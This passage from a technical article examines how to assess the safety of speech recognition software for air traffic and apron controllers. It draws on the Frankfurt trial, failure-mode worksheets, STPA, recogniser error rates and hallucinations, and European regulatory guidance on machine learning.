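At Frankfurt, simulation pilots with speech support could intervene only after the aircraft had carried out the command the software recognized. If the controller said "turn left" and the software recognized "turn right", a simulation pilot who heard the controller correctly would read back "left" while the aircraft turned right.

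A conformance monitor would not catch this error if the controller also had speech support. In *Safety Aspects of Supporting Apron Controllers with Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding*, the recognised commands went to two copies of the surface movement system, one for the controllers and one for the simulation pilots. Both would contain the right turn, and the aircraft would make it. The movement would match the record but not the spoken instruction, so only someone who remembered the instruction could notice the mistake.

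When speech recognition output controls a vehicle directly, a team can't lower the severity score on the grounds that the pilot follows the controller's voice. The team would have to score a wrong command by the movement it causes, and a wrong turn could be as serious as one made by a confused crew.

This also makes the Frankfurt trial a harder test of the software than real operations would be, because controllers saw aircraft move wrongly as a result of some of its errors. They still reported no critical situations, which counts in the software's favour. But the aircraft were taxiing, so controllers had time to stop one that turned the wrong way. They would have only seconds to stop one that began its take-off run on a wrong command.

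## Can the method cover a speech model that was trained, and what do regulators ask for?

SFMECA can cover a trained speech recogniser if the team analyses the recogniser's output. A missing stop point has the same effect on traffic whether it comes from a gap in a programmer's rules or from a neural network, so the worksheet columns for effect and severity do not change. The columns for cause and occurrence are much harder to fill in for a trained model. European regulators accept arguments about outputs to a limited extent, but they are also starting to ask for evidence about the training data and the model's performance in service.

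### Causes without a line of code

The Frankfurt software contains both hand-written and trained parts. When it failed to enter "hold abeam", the cause was a missing rule, which a programmer could have written and tested. If the recogniser outputs "november" when the controller says "november eight", the developers have no line of code to correct, because about 31 million parameters together produce every word. They can add recordings that mention that taxiway and train the model again, but they find out only afterwards whether this helped and whether it made the recognition of other words worse.

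The cause column is still useful if the team enters conditions in it instead of defects, because the team can design a test for each condition. Examples are a taxiway name that rarely occurs in the training data, an unfamiliar accent or a clipped first syllable.

Mistakes in the training data belong in this column too. If the expert who corrected the recogniser's draft transcripts at Frankfurt overlooked a believable mistake, the next version learned it as the right answer. *Safety Aspects of Supporting Apron Controllers with Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding* describes the same procedure for the 7,132 calls whose commands DLR's experts annotated. If a team also prepares its test data this way, an overlooked mistake doesn't count as an error, because the software's output matches the reference.

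A speech recogniser whose parameters no longer change normally produces the same words every time it processes the same recording. Its output varies between calls because no two sound exactly alike. A team can therefore replay a recording to reproduce a failure, which is often impossible with a transient fault in ordinary software. EUROCAE, the European body that writes technical standards for aviation equipment, has an AI working group whose web page, *WG-114*, attributes "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" to AI systems. That description is misleading for a recogniser with fixed parameters.

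### Whose errors does an average describe?

An occurrence score needs an error rate, and the error rate of a recogniser depends on who is speaking. Suppose 90% of the calls come from controllers for whom the software gets 2% of commands wrong, and 10% from controllers for whom it gets 12% wrong:

$$0.9 \times 2\% + 0.1 \times 12\% = 3\%$$

A team that scores occurrence from the average of 3% underestimates the problem fourfold for the second group.

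In the Frankfurt trial, for example, the word error rate on perfectly split calls was 2.6% for women and 3.3% for men, and the gap was wider in live use. *Safety Aspects of Supporting Apron Controllers with Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding* gives a p-value of 0.02% for the difference, from a test that compared 24 runs by women with 62 by men. But the women's runs came from only four of the 14 speakers. There are 1,001 ways to pick four people out of 14, so even if the women had been the four best-recognised speakers, the probability of that happening by chance would be about 0.1%, five times the published figure.

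The live figures suggest that voice may not fully explain the difference. Badly split calls added 1.1 percentage points to the women's word error rate and 2.2 points to the men's, and the men may have paused more often mid-call. A difference between 2.6% and 3.3% would hardly change a score on a ten-step scale. Error rates for each of the 14 controllers would be more useful for the analysis, but the article doesn't include them.

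Errors also cluster by phrase. If the recogniser mishears the way one controller says "lima", routes along taxiway L may go wrong for that controller throughout the shift. The occurrence score treats these errors as if they were scattered at random. The controller will soon learn to watch for them, but a colleague who takes over the position and sees the wrong routes will not know about the problem.

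### New airports, accents and noise

Error rates change even more between airports. HAAWAII, the project on readback errors, started with a recogniser trained on 3,000 hours of everyday English and air traffic radio. DLR reports that this recogniser got 30% to 40% of the words wrong on British and Icelandic radio traffic. Training on local recordings then cut the error rate to a fraction of that. The kinds of failure stayed the same, but an occurrence score from one site would have been badly wrong at another.

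Larger models reduce this problem but do not eliminate it. Whisper, a speech model from OpenAI, was trained on 680,000 hours of multilingual recordings. Whisper-ATC, a version adapted to air traffic control, reached a word error rate of 1.17% on a set of simulated calls, according to *Analyzing and Fine-Tuning Whisper Models for Multilingual Pilot Speech Transcription* (2025). The same paper cites an improvement of up to 60% from further training on regional speech. If this means up to 60% fewer errors, the model without regional training makes up to two and a half times as many.

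The 1.17% is also a best case. *Adapting Automatic Speech Recognition for Accented Air Traffic Control Communications* (2025) points out that Whisper-ATC was adapted to Western accents. It also reviews studies in which speech models still struggled with air traffic recordings because of fast speech, background noise, radio noise and echo.

Frankfurt's controllers had a better experience. They reported that how fast they spoke and how strictly they kept to standard phrases made no difference. This supports local training, since the recogniser had learned from 19 hours of speech from the same simulator. It is weaker evidence of how the recogniser would perform in the real control room, where microphones, background noise and stress may differ. The controllers found recognition nearly perfect at the West position but noticed small errors at East and Center.

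### Words nobody said

The Frankfurt recogniser assigns each stretch of sound to a word from a fixed list. It can pick the wrong word, but this matching limits its ability to produce long passages unrelated to the recording. Whisper generates text piece by piece from both the sound and the text it has already produced, without having to match each word to a stretch of sound. When the sound is poor or missing, it can produce a fluent sentence that nobody spoke.

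Koenecke and colleagues (2024) found in *Careless Whisper* that about 1% of their Whisper transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences. Their recordings were interviews, many of them with people who have a language disorder and pause for a long time, so the rate can't be transferred to radio calls. The same rate would still matter because a Frankfurt controller makes roughly 110 calls an hour at a normal peak, and about one transcript an hour would contain invented text.

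An invented command may be harder to notice than a misheard one because the model is likely to invent a common command. Suppose noise covers the end of a call to Lufthansa 422, and the model completes it with "hold short lima six" because that phrase often follows. The callsign is right, the stop point exists and the flight is heading towards it, so the command could pass every plausibility check.

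Language models could bring similar failures to speech understanding. *Safety Aspects of Supporting Apron Controllers with Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding* suggests that future projects adapt a pre-trained language model such as BERT because writing every rule by hand takes much effort, though it notes that rules give precise control over what the software extracts. A model trained on many routes where N8 follows N might add N8 when the controller said only N.

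BERT usually labels words already in the transcript, so it has less room to invent content than a model that writes the commands itself. A simple check could also reject any command containing a taxiway or stand that is not in the transcript. This would stop values added by the language model, but not words invented by the recogniser, because those would already be in the transcript.

The following table lists what a team would have to add to the worksheet for a trained model.

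| Failure mode | Typical condition | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated errors for one speaker or phrase | Accent, speaking habit, rare word | Error rates for each speaker and taxiway |
| Sudden rise in errors | New airport, new radio equipment, renamed taxiways | Recordings from the new setting before use |
| Invented command | Silence, noise, interrupted call | Calls with noise or silence added |
| Learned mistake | Wrong transcript in the training data | A second expert transcribes a sample without seeing the draft |
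| New error after retraining | Any change to the data or the model | Old and new versions run on the same calls |

### Retraining changes many rows at once

When a programmer changes one rule, the team can usually work out which worksheet rows to review. Retraining changes parameters throughout the model, so any row that depends on recognition may need a new occurrence score.

An updated speech model can make fewer errors overall and still introduce new ones. Suppose the old version gets 32 of 1,000 recorded commands wrong and the new version gets 25 wrong. The new version may have corrected 20 of the old errors and introduced 13 others. If the corrected errors were in greetings and the new ones are in stop points, the update has made the software more dangerous. A team can find this out only by comparing the two versions command by command.

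The comparison needs a lot of data for rare errors. In the Frankfurt figures, about 15 of the 1,837 HOLD_SHORT commands (0.8%) were wrong. If a new version got 20 wrong, the increase could easily be due to chance. The team could wait for more recordings, or investigate every new error in a stop point regardless of statistical significance.

### Enclosing the model

The Frankfurt team originally planned to have the controller approve any command from the neural network that could endanger traffic. The safety argument would then depend on the possible effects of the model's outputs, and nobody would have to explain how the model produced them.

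This works well where there are few kinds of output and their effects are mild. The surface movement system accepts only commands in an agreed notation, for known flights. A team can therefore assume that the recogniser produces the most harmful command the system would accept, at the worst moment, and work out what would happen. If the result is tolerable for every type of command, the argument holds for any recogniser, including one that the developers retrain every month. Frankfurt's apron, which has no runways or alerts, comes close to this case. But the team's own analysis still depended partly on the recogniser, because the RPNs included occurrence scores.

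Better output checking can't close all the gaps in the enclosure, which can block a false command but can't supply a missing one. If the software misses a line-up clearance and an alert fails to sound as a result, there is no output to check. A highlight on the wrong aircraft also bypasses the enclosure because it changes no data in the system, but it may lead the controller to speak to the wrong flight.

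Even for false commands, the enclosure stops only the errors that its barrier catches. The Vienna controllers corrected 54% of the faulty entries, so their attention alone would protect poorly against dangerous commands. The barrier can also share a weakness with the model, as at Frankfurt, where the recogniser and the later callsign matching use the same list of expected flights.

Moving the software can also weaken the protection against its errors. DLR wrote in 2023 that it planned, with aircraft manufacturers, to install speech software in cockpits so that pilots would no longer have to enter taxiways by hand. A wrong taxiway would then appear on the crew's own display, and pilots following the controller's spoken instructions would be a weaker safeguard.

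Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, considers it unsuitable to use "black box" systems, whose workings nobody can inspect. This objection is strongest where a model's decision takes effect before a person can judge it. It is weaker for a radar label, because the controller knows what they said and can judge the output without knowing how the model produced it.

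### Adapting the worksheet

Several researchers have tried to describe the failures of trained models in terms safety engineers can use. In *Failure Modes in Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues separate failures that an attacker causes from those that occur without an attacker. The second group includes differences between training and use, everyday disturbances such as noise, and incomplete testing. A team can use such a list the way the Frankfurt team used its 26 common root causes.

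The worksheet itself needs only modest changes:

| Column | Hand-written rule | Trained recogniser |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | No rule for a certain wording | Conditions under which errors become frequent |
| Occurrence | How often controllers use the wording | Measured error rate for each speaker, position and noise level |
| Remedy | Write the rule | Add recordings, retrain and compare versions |
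| When to repeat the analysis | When someone changes the rule | After retraining, or when speakers, equipment or taxiway names change |

Splitting the rows by accent and noise level makes the table much longer. Ten types of command, each of which can be wrong, missing or late, give 30 rows. With five accents and four noise levels, there are 600. A team can keep the work manageable by splitting rows only for commands whose failure has severe effects, such as stop points and handovers.

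These changes make the scores more realistic, but they don't help with failures in which the software works correctly. In the earlier example, a controller says 110, means 120, and "corrects" the right entry. No component has failed, so the error has no obvious row in a list of component failures.

### System-theoretic process analysis

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats accidents as a problem of control, so it can cover cases in which every component works. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) sets out the procedure. The team names the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. It then draws the system as a set of control loops, showing who gives orders to whom and what feedback they receive. For each order, the team asks when giving, withholding or mistiming it would be dangerous. Finally, it looks for scenarios that could lead to these dangerous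 cases.

For speech software that enters a line-up clearance in a tower, the questions might produce this list:

| Entry of the clearance | Possible danger |
|---|---|
| Missing, although the controller gave it | A conflicting take-off clearance causes no alert |
| Made, although the controller did not give it | The system may switch off a stop bar |
| Late | The system checks another clearance before this one arrives |

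The analyst also examines what each controller believes about the traffic and where that belief comes from. For the wrong "correction", this leads to a requirement for people as well as for software. Controllers must check with the pilot before changing a level that they remember differently.

STPA doesn't need an error rate, so analysts don't have to guess how often a trained model makes errors. For the same reason, a control centre can't use STPA to decide whether a command error rate of 2% or 0.2% is acceptable. A sensible combination would use STPA to find dangerous situations, SFMECA to trace the software failures that contribute to them, and tests on recordings to measure how often those failures occur.

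### What the law requires for a change

Regulation (EU) 2017/373 covers providers of air traffic services in Europe. It applies to any change in what it calls the functional system, which includes people, procedures and equipment. Before the change goes into service, the provider must identify hazards, set safety criteria, analyse the risks and show that the changed system meets the criteria. The provider must also specify what it will monitor afterwards to show that the service still meets them.

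The law requires a complete, documented and valid argument that gives sufficient confidence, but it does not prescribe SFMECA or any other technique. An SFMECA worksheet can be only part of this argument.

The provider must notify its authority of the planned change, and the authority decides whether to review it. It bases this decision on how severe the consequences could be and how likely the argument is to be complex or unfamiliar to the provider. The argument would probably be unfamiliar to a control centre that has never used a trained model. If the authority reviews the change, the provider has to wait for approval. A newly trained version is also a change to the equipment, so the provider needs a procedure for updates from the start.

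Fraport provides apron control at Frankfurt. EU law deals with apron management mainly in its aerodrome rules, Regulation (EU) No 139/2014, which also require a safety assessment of changes. An assessment written for an approach centre therefore can't simply serve as the approval file for an apron, even if the software is the same.

Air traffic equipment also needs a conformity assessment, separate from the provider's assessment of the change. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is updating the specifications for this conformity assessment (EASA, *NPA 2025-10*, 2025).

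### EASA's guidance on machine learning

The general law does not specify what counts as good evidence for a trained model. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) argues that judging how a machine-learning model behaves also requires looking at its training data and how it learned. The agency asks how developers selected and labelled the data, whether the data represent the intended use, and whether validation covers abnormal and extreme conditions. Evidence from outputs alone would leave several of these questions unanswered.

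But EASA also wants the amount of evidence to match the risk and the degree of reliance on the system. It says an AI tool used by an approved organisation may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. The original Frankfurt plan resembles this arrangement, but the final design doesn't meet the standard, because commands take effect without approval and controllers left some errors uncorrected. EASA also warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough".

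EASA distinguishes four levels of AI by the role of the human. The speech examples in the table are illustrations and do not come from the agency.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example with speech software |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Collects and analyses information without a link to decisions | Statistics on how busy a frequency was |
| 1 | Supports a person's perception, analysis or decisions | Highlighting the aircraft that is calling |
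| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Entering a command unless the controller intervenes |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Moving a simulated aircraft without waiting for a person |

Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues place speech recognition for controllers in Level 2A, in which a person and an AI system cooperate. They say their assessment did not explicitly address whether the AI itself was trustworthy. The assessment therefore covers the effects on controllers' work but not most of EASA's questions about data and learning.

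A single level for all speech software is also too coarse. A highlight gives information, while a label entry that the system accepts after ten seconds is an action, so the entry belongs at a higher level under EASA's definitions. However, the level doesn't measure danger. A wrong highlight after a pilot's call may do more harm than a wrong radio frequency in a label.

### Rules still in draft

EASA's guidance for Levels 1 and 2 dates from March 2024. On 3 June 2026, the agency published a draft of the next issue, which adds Level 3 and techniques such as reinforcement learning and symbolic AI. EASA (2026) invited comments until 12 August. These documents are not law, but they indicate what the agency is likely to ask for.

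EASA is preparing the binding rules in two stages. In November 2025, it proposed general specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07) in response to the European Union's AI Act. A second proposal is to apply them to individual areas of aviation. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that EASA planned this proposal for 2026. The EASA terms of reference for the project list air traffic services, ground equipment and aerodromes among the rules affected, so the outcome could affect both towers and aprons. The consultation on the first proposal is over, but by 10 September 2026 EASA had not published its responses or the second proposal, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026).

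The first proposal covers models trained on labelled or unlabelled examples but leaves generative AI for later, as Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports. The Frankfurt recogniser would be covered because it learned from recordings with correct transcripts, but a language model that writes out commands probably would not. Whisper is harder to place, since it learned from transcripts but generates its text freely. A developer who replaces an older recogniser with a large model may therefore gain accuracy but lose a clear route to approval.

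Industry is writing a standard to go with the rules. A joint committee of EUROCAE and the American standards organisation SAE International has worked on AI in aviation since 2019. Its main document, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, will give guidelines for developing and assuring aviation systems that contain machine learning. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August and September 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming for publication in June 2026, but at the end of July EUROCAE still listed the document as a draft. A companion report on human factors is planned for December 2026, and supporting information for the standard is due in mid-2027.

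A provider that wants to introduce speech software in 2026 is therefore legally required to prove that the change is safe, but the European standard for the trained part is not finished. The provider can use the drafts to structure its evidence and agree the details with its authority.

### What is in use

Air traffic control has used speech recognition longest in controller training. The FAA, MITRE and the German air navigation service provider DFS, among others, have used it in simulators to replace the people who play pilots. A recognition error there spoils an exercise but doesn't endanger any aircraft.

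There is little public information about the use of speech recognition with live traffic. The 2022 Icelandic demonstration took place in a real control room but was not regular service. The vendor's statement about an unnamed German airport is consistent with DLR's plan to have the software in Frankfurt's control room by 2026, but neither source confirms that it is running there, describes what it is allowed to do, or mentions an authority's approval.

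The Frankfurt team recommended shadow mode as a first step towards operation. The software would process live calls and experts would watch its output, but none of that output would reach the controllers' system. This would show how well the recogniser works with real microphones, real traffic and the full range of controllers.

Shadow mode can also provide much better estimates of error rates than a one-week trial. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 stop points is wrong, the team would need about 3,000 HOLD_SHORT commands with no wrong entries. One busy position would need weeks to produce these. Experts would have to check them all, and the software would first have to improve a good deal on its 0.8% error rate in the trial. Shadow mode can't show how well controllers correct errors, because they don't see the output.

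### Monitoring in service

Once a system is in service, EASA expects operators to detect falling performance, changes in the incoming data, misuse and unexpected behaviour. Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues likewise say the safety assessment must continue, using operational data and reported occurrences. For speech software, changes in the data could include new airlines, renamed taxiways, a different microphone or a new group of trainees.

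The easiest measure is to count how often controllers correct the software, but this count can stay the same while more errors go uncorrected. Suppose 7.5 of every 100 entries are faulty and controllers correct 54% of them, as in Vienna. The system records about four corrections, and about 3.5 faulty entries remain. If, a year later, 15 of every 100 entries are faulty and the controllers, now less attentive, correct 27% of them, the system again records about four corrections, but about 11 faulty entries remain.

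A provider therefore needs regular samples of recordings that experts transcribe and annotate without first seeing the software's output. If the software normally gets 2.4% of commands wrong, a sample of 1,000 should contain about 24 errors. Random variation would usually give between 15 and 34, so a doubling to 48 would stand out. But the same sample might include only 50 commands from any one controller, with about one error among them, which is too few to show that the software has started to fail for that person. Sampling more calls from new staff and from controllers who report problems would make such a failure easier to find.
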